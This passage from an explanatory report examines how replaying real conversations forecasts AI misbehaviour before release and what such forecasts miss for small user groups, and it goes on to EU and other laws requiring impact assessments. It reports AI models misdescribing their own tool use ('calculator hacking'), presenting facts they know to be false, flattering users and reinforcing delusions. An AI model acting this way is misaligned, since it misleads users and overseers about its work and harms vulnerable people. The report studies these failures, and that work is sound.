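The study used about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 from four models in the GPT-5 series. In the main test, the researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about its use of tools. They finalised these forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had improved the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

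OpenAI's existing alternative was a set of "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared the two methods on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Replay's lead was smaller across all 27 cases, with 20 correct predictions to the challenging prompts' 16.

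To predict whether a type of failure will become more or less common, the researchers compare the simulated rates of the old and new models, so a bias that affects both tends to cancel out. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. The real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' precision, because the rates ranged from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000, and a forecast can be off by a factor of two and still fit that pattern well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

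The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool to do a sum but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The largest errors mostly remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

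Replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were, on average, no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, although they were better in 11 of the 20 categories. They were also better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts are most useful when rates change this much, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will.

The audit for new failures has had one success. Williams and colleagues found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

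### Public conversations and the detection limit

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT models. The researchers regenerated the last answer in about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models.

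Results from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private data, but still informative. Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with the private data. The WildChat results also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They were much worse for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in these older chats. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll also suspect that people who volunteer their chats hold back sensitive ones.

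A failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 conversations. But an audit may not recognise a new kind of failure from one appearance. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. On that assumption, they needed about 700,000 conversations to reach a similar limit of 0.00286%. Those conversations took place after GPT-5.4 was released.

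WildChat's main advantage for studying groups is that anyone can sort it by language or fluency. A group that wrote 1% of the sample would have about 1,000 conversations. If they came from different people, that would be enough to detect a rise in ordinary wrong answers from 10% to 15%. It would be far too few to detect rare misbehaviour, because at a rate of 30 per 100,000 we would expect only 0.3 cases in the group.

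### What the forecasts show about groups

Williams and colleagues forecast rates by type of behaviour, but their paper doesn't break these down by age, language, country or any other trait of the user. A rate for all users can hide a failing group. Suppose a new model becomes ten times as likely to misbehave, but only towards a group that sends 1% of messages. If the group's rate was previously the same as everyone else's, the overall rate rises by 9%. The typical forecast error is far larger than that, and rates under one model often varied more from week to week than they changed between models, so neither the forecast nor the check after release would draw attention to the group.

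The 20 categories also leave out most ordinary bad service. "Fabricated facts", for instance, covers only information the model presents as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise. No category covers honest mistakes, condescending replies or answers to questions the user didn't ask. OpenAI points out that replay can measure any property of a model's answers, so a developer could add these failures. The developer could also group the conversations by user traits that show in the text. Eloundou and colleagues did something similar when they regenerated answers to real messages under different names.

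Replay could also help a search for unknown groups. Slice discovery needs a list of bad answers and the conversations that led to them, and replay produces one. Williams and colleagues did not try this, and for many kinds of failure the list would be short. At the rates forecast for GPT-5.4, 200,000 conversations would contain about 250 fabricated facts but only two or three cases of extremism.

### Whose conversations are missing

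The sample came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out OpenAI staff, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the coding agent Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. It also left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all models except the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering.

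These exclusions probably affect some groups more than others. Someone who is ashamed of a question, or afraid that a partner will read it, has a reason to choose a Temporary Chat. Someone who cannot understand a landlord's letter may attach a photo of it instead of typing it out. A bank's customers may use an OpenAI model through the bank's help service without opening ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues do not compare the excluded conversations with the rest, but they caution that their rates best represent the traffic that remained.

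OpenAI later used the method on a narrower set of tasks. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, it simulated that model's deployment on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour by coding agents, but it doesn't show how the model serves the public.

People who have not yet started using a chatbot are missing from any replay. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more than a billion in September 2026, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Conversations from the earlier date would have been a poor guide to any group that arrived in between. OpenAI acknowledges that past traffic may not match future traffic after a major product change, a new tool or a world event. A new feature can also bring in people for whom the old product was useless. If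 a company adds spoken answers for people who have trouble reading, its old conversations cannot show how those people will use the feature.

### Privacy and group analysis

Before the replay, software removed account identifiers and other identifying information from the conversations. This protection is important because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes. The more traits a record contains, the easier it is to identify the person. A message from a 71-year-old Welsh speaker with epilepsy might point to one person in a small town.

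Removing identities also makes groups of users harder to study. Without account details, researchers cannot look up a user's age or country. They also cannot tell whether 20 bad answers went to 20 people or to one, or follow someone whose condition worsens over several conversations. Deleting personal details from the text may remove other clues to a user's group, such as a name or home town.

Developers can still count groups without revealing who belongs to them, as OpenAI did when it estimated how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. A developer could also have software label conversations by trait before removing the identities, then study failure rates by label. But someone has to choose the labels, and a label like "possible psychosis" is itself sensitive information about a user. Some information can also reach outsiders safely. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI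 models, has released a dataset that describes how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude while protecting their privacy.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Replay regenerates one answer, so it cannot show how the user would have reacted to it. The earlier answers in the conversation also come from the old model. These limits matter when a small change in each answer gradually changes the user's behaviour.

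Suppose that, in a calm conversation, the old model endorses a user's delusion in 1% of its answers and the new model does so in 5%. After the first endorsement, the user becomes more insistent, and either model then endorses the delusion half the time. On the 20th answer, the old model's rate is 9.5% and the new model's is 33.0%. Replaying the old model's conversations with the new model would forecast only 12.8%, because the old model had kept most of them calm. The forecast would correctly show that the new model is worse, but would greatly understate the difference.

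Some evidence suggests that this problem is small on average. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts. The comparison between conversations from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also suggests that earlier answers usually have a limited effect. But these results pool all kinds of conversation, so they could hide a large effect on a few users whose conversations are long and troubled. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden, large change in what models can do.

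### Could replay have caught the sycophantic update?

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a useful test case because OpenAI has explained how its checks failed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

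Replay would probably have produced plenty of examples, because the fault affected ordinary conversations and became clear to the company within about two days of use. Reading a few thousand regenerated answers alongside the originals might well have been enough to reveal it.

But somebody would have had to look for it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. The 20 categories in the 2026 study don't include flattery either. An open-ended audit might have found it, but the calculator case is too little evidence to assume it would have.

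OpenAI also tried its model with real users before the release, but drew the wrong conclusion from the results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable user trial. The trial did not prevent the mistake because it measured whether people liked the answers. A forecast that sycophantic answers would double, for example, might have been harder to dismiss than a few testers' impressions.

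OpenAI admitted that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Replaying single answers also misses how these interactions change. OpenAI has also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases. A replay could reproduce that effect only if it included the stored memory.

### People in mental-health crisis

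A general rise in flattery is easier to detect than harm to the people most vulnerable to it. In October 2025, OpenAI published initial estimates of how many users showed signs of three kinds of distress, which overlap:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

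For suicide, the share of users includes only those who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes those with less direct signs of suicidal thoughts. Bentley et al. (2026) put the number of these users at roughly 1.2 million a week.

A random sample of 200,000 messages would include about 20 with signs of psychosis or mania. If the model answered a fifth of them badly, the sample would contain four bad answers, fewer than the ten that Williams and colleagues assume their audit needs. The overall failure rate would be 0.002%, below the detection limit of both the WildChat test and the larger private sample.

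Finding those 20 messages is also difficult. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that found all 20 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages would return about 220 messages, 200 of them false alarms. Clinicians also sometimes disagree about whether responses to such messages are acceptable, and reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time.

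By the time of the 2026 study, OpenAI had categories for these failures, so its forecasts can be compared with what happened. The rates are per 100,000 answers:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

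All three forecasts were in the wrong direction when compared with GPT-5.2's actual rates. Williams and colleagues count the direction for self-harm as correct because the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 had been higher still, at 6.2. The 92% success rate excludes emotional reliance and delusional beliefs because those categories had no challenging-prompts score to compare.

If the simulation used about 200,000 conversations, the forecast for delusional beliefs came from about six bad answers, so chance could explain its error. Chance cannot plausibly explain the error for emotional reliance, where the forecast would have come from about 21 bad answers and the actual rate implies about 64. A developer relying on that forecast would have expected a slight improvement, but the rate rose to about two and a half times its previous level.

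These rates also have the wrong denominator for judging how well the model serves people in crisis. A rate of 5.2 per 100,000 answers is small, but so is the share of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania, which OpenAI estimates at about 10 in 100,000. The two figures come from different months and use different definitions, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable failure rate. To calculate a reliable rate, OpenAI would need to count the bad answers among its replies to these users alone.

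### Testing after somebody has named the group

OpenAI tested for self-harm and suicide before these figures appeared, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. The scores show that the earlier version had a serious weakness that a targeted test could find, but not how often users got bad answers, because OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5.

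*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites legal filings that call OpenAI's testing for such behaviour badly inadequate. It adds that, apart from a few company reports, outsiders know little about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users.

Newer tests use simulated conversations to study longer exchanges. In August 2026, Transluce reported on more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these are not estimates of real failure rates. Transluce also had to test the older models through the API, where they may behave differently than they did in the apps people used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*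 (2026) also lists mental-health tests with simulated users.

Replay could also focus on a known group. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the overall rate. To collect 10,000 messages with signs of psychosis or mania, a developer would have to search about 100 million messages, which is feasible for a company with a billion weekly users. If the model answered 500 of the 10,000 badly, it would fail on 5% of such messages, which would add 0.5 failures per 100,000 messages to the overall rate. A random sample could hardly measure a rate that low. The developer would still need a way to detect the group, and so would have to know what to look for.

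*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to get more information from a small sample. It estimates the probability that a query produces a bad answer over many attempts, rather than recording whether a single answer is bad. The method could use 100 failed jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) to forecast whether any of 100,000 similar ones would succeed. A developer could likewise have a model answer each of the 20 messages from people in crisis hundreds of times. This would give a much better estimate of how the model handles those messages, but they might come from only a few people, and the next person in crisis may write something quite different.

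## Laws that require affected groups to be named in advance

A targeted test is possible only if someone has thought of the group to test, and some laws try to make sure that someone does. The most important is Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It requires certain organisations to record which people an AI system is likely to affect before they start using it. The Act calls the resulting document a fundamental rights impact assessment because it concerns rights such as privacy, equal treatment and social security.

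### Who has to assess what

Article 27 applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, rather than to the providers that build it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, it covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 96*, from the Act's explanatory introduction, includes education, healthcare, social services and housing among public services.

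The system must also be "high-risk", which here means that it serves a purpose listed in an annex to the Act, in areas such as education, recruitment, public benefits, policing and asylum. A city that uses AI to evaluate housing benefit claims will need an assessment, and so will a bank that uses it to score loan applicants. A private company that uses AI to rank CVs usually will not, even though recruitment is a high-risk use.

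Some systems in these areas are exempt from the duty because their provider decides that they only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, warns that providers may interpret this exception too broadly. One of its examples is a system that assesses asylum seekers' language to help officials establish their country of origin. A provider might call this preparatory, but an uncorrected error could lead officials to wrongly refuse someone asylum. If the provider claimed the exception, Article 27 would not require anyone to list speakers of a rare dialect, even if the system worked badly for them.

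The assessment has six elements. The table shows how a city might complete them for a system that reads claims for housing benefit.

| Element | Invented example |
|---|---|
| (a) How the deployer will use the system | It reads each claim and recommends approval or refusal |
| (b) For how long and how often | Three years, 8,000 claims a year |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Claimants and their families |
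| (d) The specific risks of harm to them | Wrongly losing the money for their rent |
| (e) Human oversight | A caseworker reads every claim before refusing it |
| (f) What happens if the harm occurs | Claimants can complain, and the city can suspend the system |

### How detailed the list must be

Point (c) requires the categories of people and groups likely to be affected "in the specific context". Article 27 does not set a minimum level of detail, and *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025) notes that the Act does not define an affected group. The table's entry, "claimants and their families", is true but does not help identify which claimants the system fails, because it includes all of them.

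The reference to a specific context suggests that a deployer should look more closely at the people it serves. Many claimants in one city might write in a second language, while many in another might be elderly and rely on a relative to fill in the form. Russo Botero and Scott's definition of affected groups includes people with limited language proficiency, people from rural areas, renters, homeless people, and people with several of these traits.

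Any gap in point (c) carries over into the rest of the assessment, because point (d) covers the risks to the people identified in point (c) and point (f) covers what the deployer will do about those risks. If the city doesn't list second-language writers, it has no reason to consider whether the system misreads their claims or to plan a response.

Article 27 requires the deployer to list the affected groups but not to test the system on them. The deployer need only take account of what the provider has told it. In similar cases, the deployer may also reuse an earlier assessment, so a city with many recent immigrants could end up with a list written for a city that has few.

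The duty applies to the first use of the system, and the deployer must update the assessment if it considers any element out of date. If complaints later showed that the system fails people who dictate their claims, the city should add that group to the assessment. The deployer must also send the completed template to the national authority that supervises AI systems. FRA adds that a summary goes into a public EU database, with exceptions for policing, migration, asylum and border control.

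### When the duty begins

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Deployers must now comply from 2 December 2027, as the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* confirms.

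If a system is already on the market when the rules begin, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system with an unchanged design indefinitely without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may matter less for systems built on language models if their providers often replace the underlying model, though the regulation does not specify whether that counts as a significant change.

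The Commission's AI Office published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026. Its questions follow the structure of Article 27 of the AI Act. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office also invited deployers to try the draft on their own systems. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had set out the key elements of a model template more than two years earlier.

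The July 2026 changes also make it easier to reuse a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Deployers may refer to its relevant sections or copy them into the new assessment. But CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, describes these older assessments as often minimal, with no public disclosure or participation. An assessment of how a city stores claimants' data may also fail to identify whose claims the system misunderstands.

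### What the provider must measure and pass on

A city can name a group without knowing how well the system works for it. The provider is in a better position to find out, and three parts of the AI Act require it to look into this:

- Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training and test data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. It must then take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.
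- Article 13 requires the instructions for deployers to include, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used.
- Annex IV requires the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities, to include the system's accuracy for such groups.

These duties are closer to the tests in earlier sections than Article 27 is, because they involve measuring performance. But they do not specify which groups to measure, how many people to include or how large a gap is acceptable. A provider could report separate figures for men and women but leave out second-language writers. Checking the data can also miss the trait that matters. A model trained on chest X-rays balanced by age and sex could still fail patients without a chest drain.

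To measure a gap between groups, a provider often needs sensitive information, such as people's ethnicity, religion or health. EU privacy law restricts the use of such data, but the AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the European Union extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, including chatbots. The new article does not require any of them to check for bias.

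To meet the conditions, the developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. It also cannot share the data with other parties, which makes outside checks harder. These conditions are easier to meet for a developer who suspects a particular problem, such as worse answers for people with epilepsy. Someone who wants to search health data for groups nobody has thought of would find it harder to explain why the data are strictly necessary.

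### A model without an intended purpose

Article 27 requires deployers to describe how they will use a system "in line with its intended purpose". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* explains that this purpose is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A deployer can work out from this who is likely to be affected by a system that assesses benefit claims, but a general-purpose model has no single context from which to do so.

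One expert interviewed by FRA helps organisations to assess their AI systems. The expert's organisation uses a questionnaire covering 50 fundamental rights, and first establishes what the system does and where it is used so that it can leave out the rights that are not relevant. An assessor could leave out very few rights for a general-purpose model, because it has no single purpose.

The AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers must document how they built a model and which tasks it is meant for, and must give information to companies that build products with it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. None of these rules requires providers to list the groups likely to get worse answers.

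The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers can follow to show that they comply, does not require such a list either. It concentrates on four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Providers must also consider other systemic risks, and the code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk. But a chatbot that gives a few thousand recent immigrants poor advice about their tenancies would probably not count as a systemic risk.

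Much of the code concerns how a company organises its work. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains Commitment 8, which requires a provider to decide who within the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks systemic risks. This could help a company act once somebody has reported that its model fails a particular group, but it doesn't help identify the group.

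Most everyday use of a chatbot also falls outside Article 27. Someone at home who asks ChatGPT about a rash is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal use, and the article does not cover OpenAI, which is neither a public body nor a bank. Even a public body can run a chatbot without an assessment if the purpose is not high-risk. A European city would probably not need an assessment for a chatbot like the New York one that gave wrong advice about tips, because answering general questions about the law is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

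The list mostly covers systems that help organisations make decisions about people, so it helps the people being assessed more than it helps people who use a chatbot themselves.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may apply to some chatbots. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks every year, including risks to fundamental rights, children and people's mental well-being. The July 2026 regulation makes these assessments the starting point for supervising AI systems that qualify as, or are part of, one of these platforms or search engines. A company covered by the Act would have to consider some broad groups, such as children, but CECU finds that platforms' assessments so far use vague metrics and involve civil society very little.

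### Passing information down the chain

Article 27 can apply to a general-purpose model when somebody gives it a high-risk purpose. If a software company uses OpenAI's model to build a city's system for assessing housing-benefit claims, the company is the provider of a high-risk system and has the duties in Articles 10 and 13. The city is the deployer, which must list the affected groups. OpenAI must agree in writing to give the software company the information and technical access it needs to comply.

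The city could instead set up an ordinary chatbot to assess the claims. It would then become the provider as well as the deployer, and would have to measure the system's performance for different groups. The July 2026 regulation requires the original provider to help in such cases, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This help includes telling the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", but the original provider can only pass on the failures it knows about.

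The city knows who its claimants are, but it handles too few claims to detect errors in small groups quickly. If a group makes up 1% of its 8,000 claims a year, the city would need about four years to collect the 316 cases needed to detect a rise in errors from 10% to 15%. A software company with 50 such cities as customers could collect that many in about a month, if the cities could legally share their records. OpenAI has far more data than either, but few of its conversations resemble a benefit claim.

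### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply directly to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, regardless of intended purpose. But these laws mainly aim to prevent catastrophes, and they rely on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to thousands of people in separate conversations, no single conversation would reach that threshold. The law does require developers to state a new model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Speakers of an unsupported language could learn from this that theirs is not on the list, but a developer can comply without naming any group that its model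 serves badly.

### Three other ways to draw up a list

New York City's Local Law 144 fixes the groups itself. Employers there may use automated tools to select candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has checked the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then compares the rates:

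impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 40% of white men, the highest rate, and 24% of Asian women, the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.6. Including combinations of race and sex is a strength because it can expose fairness gerrymandering. In Kearns and colleagues' example, black women and white men would each have an impact ratio of zero.

An employer cannot leave a group off the list to hide poor results, and results for different tools are easy to compare. But the list does not include age, disability or language. An auditor may also omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so results for the smallest listed groups can go unreported. The law sets no minimum ratio. Its measure also does not apply to a chatbot that explains a tenancy agreement, because the chatbot selects no one and so has no selection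 rate to report.

Canada requires federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. Departments publish the results. The answers determine which of four levels the system is assigned, and higher levels require stronger safeguards, such as more human involvement. One question is whether the people the department serves are particularly vulnerable, but a department can answer "yes" without working out which of those people the system would fail.

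The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a more open-ended method called HUDERIA. A committee adopted it in November 2024, and it is not legally binding. Assessors study the system's context, identify the people it could affect and involve them in the assessment. They then judge how serious each possible harm is, how many people it would affect and whether it is reversible. They also consider how their own backgrounds might limit which people they think of.

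HUDERIA is the most likely of the three to identify a group that lawmakers did not anticipate, because affected people can suggest it. CECU praises its emphasis on involving them and its option of stopping a project, but notes that the tools for doing so are still in development. HUDERIA depends much more on the assessors' effort than Local Law 144 does, because every auditor in New York has to calculate the same ratios.

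### What organisations do now

No deployer has yet had to complete an assessment under Article 27, so the best evidence is what organisations have done without that requirement. FRA conducted 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical matters and legal or business risks.

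Some organisations checked for bias, but mainly bias related to a few familiar traits. One employer tested for differences by gender and age, which raised awareness but did not lead to any new measures. An organisation that used AI to assess prisoners commissioned two audits. They found no bias related to the variables the system used, but this cannot rule out a failure linked to something the system does not record.

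The interviews took place before guidance was available, and 38 are too few to show how common these practices are across Europe. Several organisations asked for templates, training and advice on detecting bias. One provider said it had not developed its own guidelines because its customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights. Article 27 could change that, since a city that has to describe the risks to particular groups has a reason to ask its supplier about them.

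### Consulting the people affected

Recital 96 suggests that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but Article 27 does not require it. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, considers this involvement essential and argues that early advice from human rights bodies could also make the process more cost-effective. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), unofficial guidance for EU-funded researchers, also has a separate part on participation.

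Russo Botero and Scott fear that without outside participation the assessment will become a box-ticking exercise. They want deployers to discuss the system with affected people and specialists, explain how they responded to any concerns, and keep a record that others can examine. They also want stopping the project to remain a real option. A Dutch assessment method that brings together people from different disciplines offers some support for their view. CECU says the method encourages serious reflection but can become superficial without someone to guide the discussion.

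Since 2009, Catalonia has used a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. According to Russo Botero and Scott, outside audits found that it treated prisoners with mental health problems or addictions, and those in severe poverty, more harshly. These outside audits identified three groups that a standard list of sex, race and age would have missed. The audits used limited samples, so the size of the problem is uncertain. For years the authorities did not tell prisoners about the assessment or its consequences, so the people most likely to notice a pattern had little chance to report it.

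Deployers object mainly to cost and uncertainty. Two of FRA's interviewees, from a provider and a deployer of a public-benefits system, complained that the duty was not yet clearly defined, and a provider in education found it hard to keep up with changing criteria for assessing risks. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU businesses were among the stakeholders who lobbied for a two-year pause on enforcing the high-risk rules. However, several of FRA's interviewees thought the Act would help providers build better systems and compete on equal terms.

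The cost is a reasonable concern, and Russo Botero and Scott accept that public participation will need extra funding. A small town might struggle to pay for several meetings, interpreters and a specialist before it buys a piece of software. The deployer also has to decide whom to invite. Renters and disabled people often have associations that can send a representative, but people who both write in a second language and rely on dictation probably do not.

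## What a list catches and what a search catches

People who list affected groups start from what they know about the users, while a search starts from what the users typed. The two methods therefore tend to find different groups.

### An invented housing-benefits chatbot

Suppose a city plans a chatbot that tells residents which housing benefits they can claim. Article 27 probably would not require an assessment, because the chatbot only gives advice, but the city writes one anyway. An official lists the affected groups as older people, disabled people and migrants. The list is reasonable because all three groups include many people who rely on housing benefits and may find a chatbot hard to use.

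Before release, 6,000 residents try the chatbot, with one conversation each. A language-model judge compares its answers with caseworkers' answers and finds serious mistakes in 477 conversations (8%). Clustering software then finds three slices with high failure rates, and officials read the conversations and name them:

| Slice | Conversations | Failures | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pasted from scanned letters | 180 | 63 (35%) | Scanning has garbled dates and amounts |
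| Questions asked for a relative | 300 | 75 (25%) | The chatbot applies the rules to the person typing |
| Irregular income | 420 | 84 (20%) | The chatbot treats one month's pay as typical |
| Everything else | 5,100 | 255 (5%) | Various |

Testing the listed groups might not have revealed any of this. Suppose migrants had 1,200 of the conversations, including 60 with scanned letters, 60 about relatives and 120 about irregular income. At the failure rates in the table, the chatbot would fail 9.0% of migrants and 7.7% of everyone else, a gap that chance could easily explain. Testing older people would also miss the problem with relatives. A tester would recruit people over 70, who would ask about their own benefits, but the chatbot fails when a woman of 45 asks on behalf of her father.

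The search also misses some users. The chatbot may give blind residents correct answers in tables that a screen reader reads out in a confusing order, and the text of the conversation would not show this. Residents who cannot read did not take part in the trial. If eight deaf people whose first language is a sign language took part and the chatbot failed four of them, those four errors would probably go unnoticed in a larger cluster. The entry "disabled people" on the list would lead to blind and deaf residents if somebody divided it into more specific groups.

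Both methods could miss a woman who is leaving a violent partner and asks how to take her name off a joint claim. The usual answer is that the city will write to both people at their old address. That is correct for most couples, so the judge would pass it, but it could put her in danger. Someone who works in a women's refuge would probably think of this immediately.

### What a list offers

A written list makes it clearer who is responsible. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes impact assessments as a way to establish accountability and make harms visible. If the city writes that it will test the chatbot with deaf residents and then doesn't, a resident or a regulator can point to a specific broken promise. Russo Botero and Scott also want people to be able to challenge an assessment's results. But the city has promised nothing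 to people it left off the list. It could also promise to run a search, but that promise is harder to enforce because a careless search and a careful one can both find nothing.

The people affected can also help make the list. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes workshops in which participants mapped a public system using its entry in an algorithm register, a public record of the algorithms a government uses. Some participants added little to the map beyond counsellors and support organisations for young people. They mostly asked questions, such as whether citizens could tell which data the system used. They also doubted that requests for information would work, because the register did not list the department that handled them. Consultation may therefore be more useful for finding weaknesses in a plan than for adding to a list.

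The people most at risk may not come to a workshop. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) cite surveys suggesting that people on low incomes and people from ethnic minorities are among the least likely to engage with AI. A search can find their problems without a workshop, but only if they took part in the trial, and they may have stayed away from that too.

A list can include people who are absent from the data, which no search can do. The city can write down "people who cannot read", recruit ten of them and watch them try the housing chatbot. People disagree about whether an assessment should cover those who don't use the system. *Farsight* (2024) presents a tool that helps people building AI applications identify possible harms, including harms to non-users, such as pupils who feel left behind because they do not use a tutoring app. Some participants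 thought these harms were crucial and others thought them irrelevant. For the housing chatbot, the answer should depend on whether the city also plans to close its advice desk.

Testing three groups takes much less data than testing a thousand, but the groups on a short list tend to be broad. In the example, the category "migrants" includes 60 conversations involving scanned letters and 960 ordinary ones, so a 35% failure rate in the scanned-letter conversations barely shows in the category's overall rate.

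### Where a list falls short

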